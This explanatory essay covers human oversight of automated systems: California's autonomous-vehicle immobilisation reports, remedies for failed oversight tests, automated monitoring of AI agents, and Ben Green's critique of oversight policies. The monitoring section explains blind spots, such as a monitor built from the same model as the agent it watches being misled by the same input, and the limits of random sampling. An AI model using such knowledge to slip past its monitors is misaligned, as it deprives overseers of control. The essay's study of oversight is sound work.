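California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to learn of immobilised autonomous cars only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. It now requires companies to report them. In the DMV's *Vehicle immobilization reporting template*, companies enter where each car stood and for how long, what they tried before someone moved it, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several immobilised cars. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on test vehicles began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Companies must also report miles travelled, so the department can calculate the number of immobilisations per mile.

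The California DMV does not appear to have published any immobilisation figures by early December 2026. The new reports replace its annual counts of disengagements, when a test vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. The department warned that those counts were not designed for comparing companies, and they left out commercial services, according to its *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026).

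Even a complete rate per mile would not show how well oversight works, because

immobilisations per mile = requests for help per mile × share of requests that end in an immobilisation

Suppose one company's cars request help every 100 miles, and one request in 1,000 ends with an immobilised car. Another company's cars request help every 1,000 miles, and one request in 100 ends that way. Both companies have ten immobilisations per million miles, but the second company's overseers fail ten times as often when a car needs them. Regulators would need the number of requests and the response times to tell the two companies apart.

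Records held by others do not fill the gap. San Francisco told the commission that its own records could not fully show how the stalled cars affected its emergency services. Outside driving, Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the closest thing to a published test that plants errors for people overseeing AI to catch. Its 13.6% refusal rate comes from over 1,000 testers, so the 95% interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%.

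### Choosing what to change

If a test fails, the deployer should temporarily limit the system that same day while it finds out which step failed. The right permanent remedy depends on that step.

| Option | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add capacity | Long waits and rushed reviews | Hiring and training take months |
| Cap the number of systems or cases | The same problems, when the deployer needs a quick remedy | Fewer people get the service |
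| Slow the system | A time budget that is slightly too short | Delay can cause harm of its own |
| Narrow its use | Failures concentrated in one setting | The deployer must know where failures occur |
| Make it safe without help | Lost contact and late answers | Some systems have no safe state |
| Hand monitoring to software | Too many actions for people to read | It has blind spots and still needs people |
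| Stop | No other option passes a retest | People lose the benefits, and the old process has errors too |

The control room that failed the surge test by a few percentage points could fill a seventh seat, which takes about six more people. Or it could limit the fleet to about 400 cars, since fewer cars send fewer urgent requests. It can also do both, imposing the cap today and lifting it once the new assistants have qualified.

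Slowing the cars may not help enough. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 45 metres ahead, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h would give the car 4.7 seconds to start braking instead of 2.1, which is still too little time to rely on a remote assistant. Delay is more useful in office work. An AI agent that holds each bank transfer for an hour gives a person time to cancel a wrong one, provided that nobody needs the money within the hour.

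Narrowing a system's use keeps the service running where it works. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company then paused freeway driving everywhere, having offered it in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The state's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. A deployer can likewise restrict a system first and investigate afterwards when its own tests reveal a problem.

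When the connection or the queue fails, the most robust option is to make the system safe without help, because the outcome then no longer depends on either. A car that can clear a junction by itself passes the loss-of-contact test even if nobody answers, and so does an office that keeps paying claimants while it waits for an answer. This does not work when every state is harmful. An algorithm that ranks patients for a scarce transplant can't leave things as they are, because someone may die while waiting.

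### Handing the monitoring to software

Automated monitoring is often the better choice for routine screening of many similar actions. Software doesn't get tired or bored, and it can check every action within a fraction of a second. In Anthropic's experiment, having a person approve whatever the software let through would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%, if the person's misses were independent of the software's.

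An automated monitor still needs people to respond to its alarms, find out what it misses and decide when to stop the system. Waymo's automatic alert for surges in requests, for example, supports a team of incident managers who are on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat automated warnings as support for human overseers. They also include judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and a monitor can't settle whether the rules it checks decisions against are fair.

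Finding what the monitor misses is the hardest of these jobs. Suppose it lets through nearly all of an agent's 10,000 actions a day, and a person reads 100 of those at random each day, which takes 50 minutes. If the person finds nothing harmful in 30 working days, the true rate of harmful actions could still be 0.1%, or about ten a day. Seeded errors work better here, because a monitor can process thousands of them overnight without learning to recognise them as tests. But they cover only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of, so people still need to investigate complaints and accidents to find new ones.

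A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the system it watches. If a provider builds both from the same AI model, an input that misleads one may mislead the other. A deployer should therefore prefer a monitor built differently and repeat the seeded-error test whenever either changes.

### Green's objection to relying on overseers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, questions whether human oversight should count as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which first appeared in 2021, he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They can't reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they override it in ways that can introduce new errors. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford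 School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

His second point is that such a policy can be worse than none when the oversight doesn't work. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone adopts it because a caseworker will check the results. The caseworker can't catch the errors, but their presence gives everyone a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm. Without the oversight requirement, in his view, the agency would have had to improve the algorithm or give it up.

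Green would shift the burden to institutions in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirically that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For the benefits office, the evidence that oversight works would include a seeded-error test before launch.

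Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, and respond by asking when it is effective. Their four requirements imply that oversight fails for identifiable reasons, such as missing authority or information, which a deployer can often correct. Gaube and colleagues also believe that better arrangements can make oversight work. They concede, however, that it fails easily, that researchers do not yet understand what it needs to succeed, and that in some cases it may be beyond human ability.

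They also distinguish three levels of success, which helps show where the disagreement lies. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Green's evidence comes mainly from people judging an algorithm's predictions, so it counts most against error detection and synergy. It counts less against a remote assistant who answers a car's request, because the car has already detected that it needs help.

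Green's proposal has drawbacks. Experiments before adoption usually involve alert volunteers over a short period, so an agency could pass them and still find that oversight fails a year later, when its staff are tired. A strict standard might also lead an agency to keep an old process that makes more mistakes than the algorithm would make even with weak oversight. The fairest trial would compare all the errors under the new arrangement with all those under the old one, and the agency would need to repeat it once the system was in use.

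Both sides want evidence that oversight works, so the practical dispute is about what to do while the evidence is unclear. An office that needs its caseworkers to catch 80% of errors, and sees them catch 28 of 40 in a test, has neither passed nor clearly failed. Green's rule would keep the algorithm out of use until further tests showed that oversight works, while a rule that presumes it works would let the algorithm run. Claimants lose money when an error gets through, but they can't arrange more tests. The office can, so it is reasonable to make it show that its oversight works before the algorithm can stop anyone's payment.
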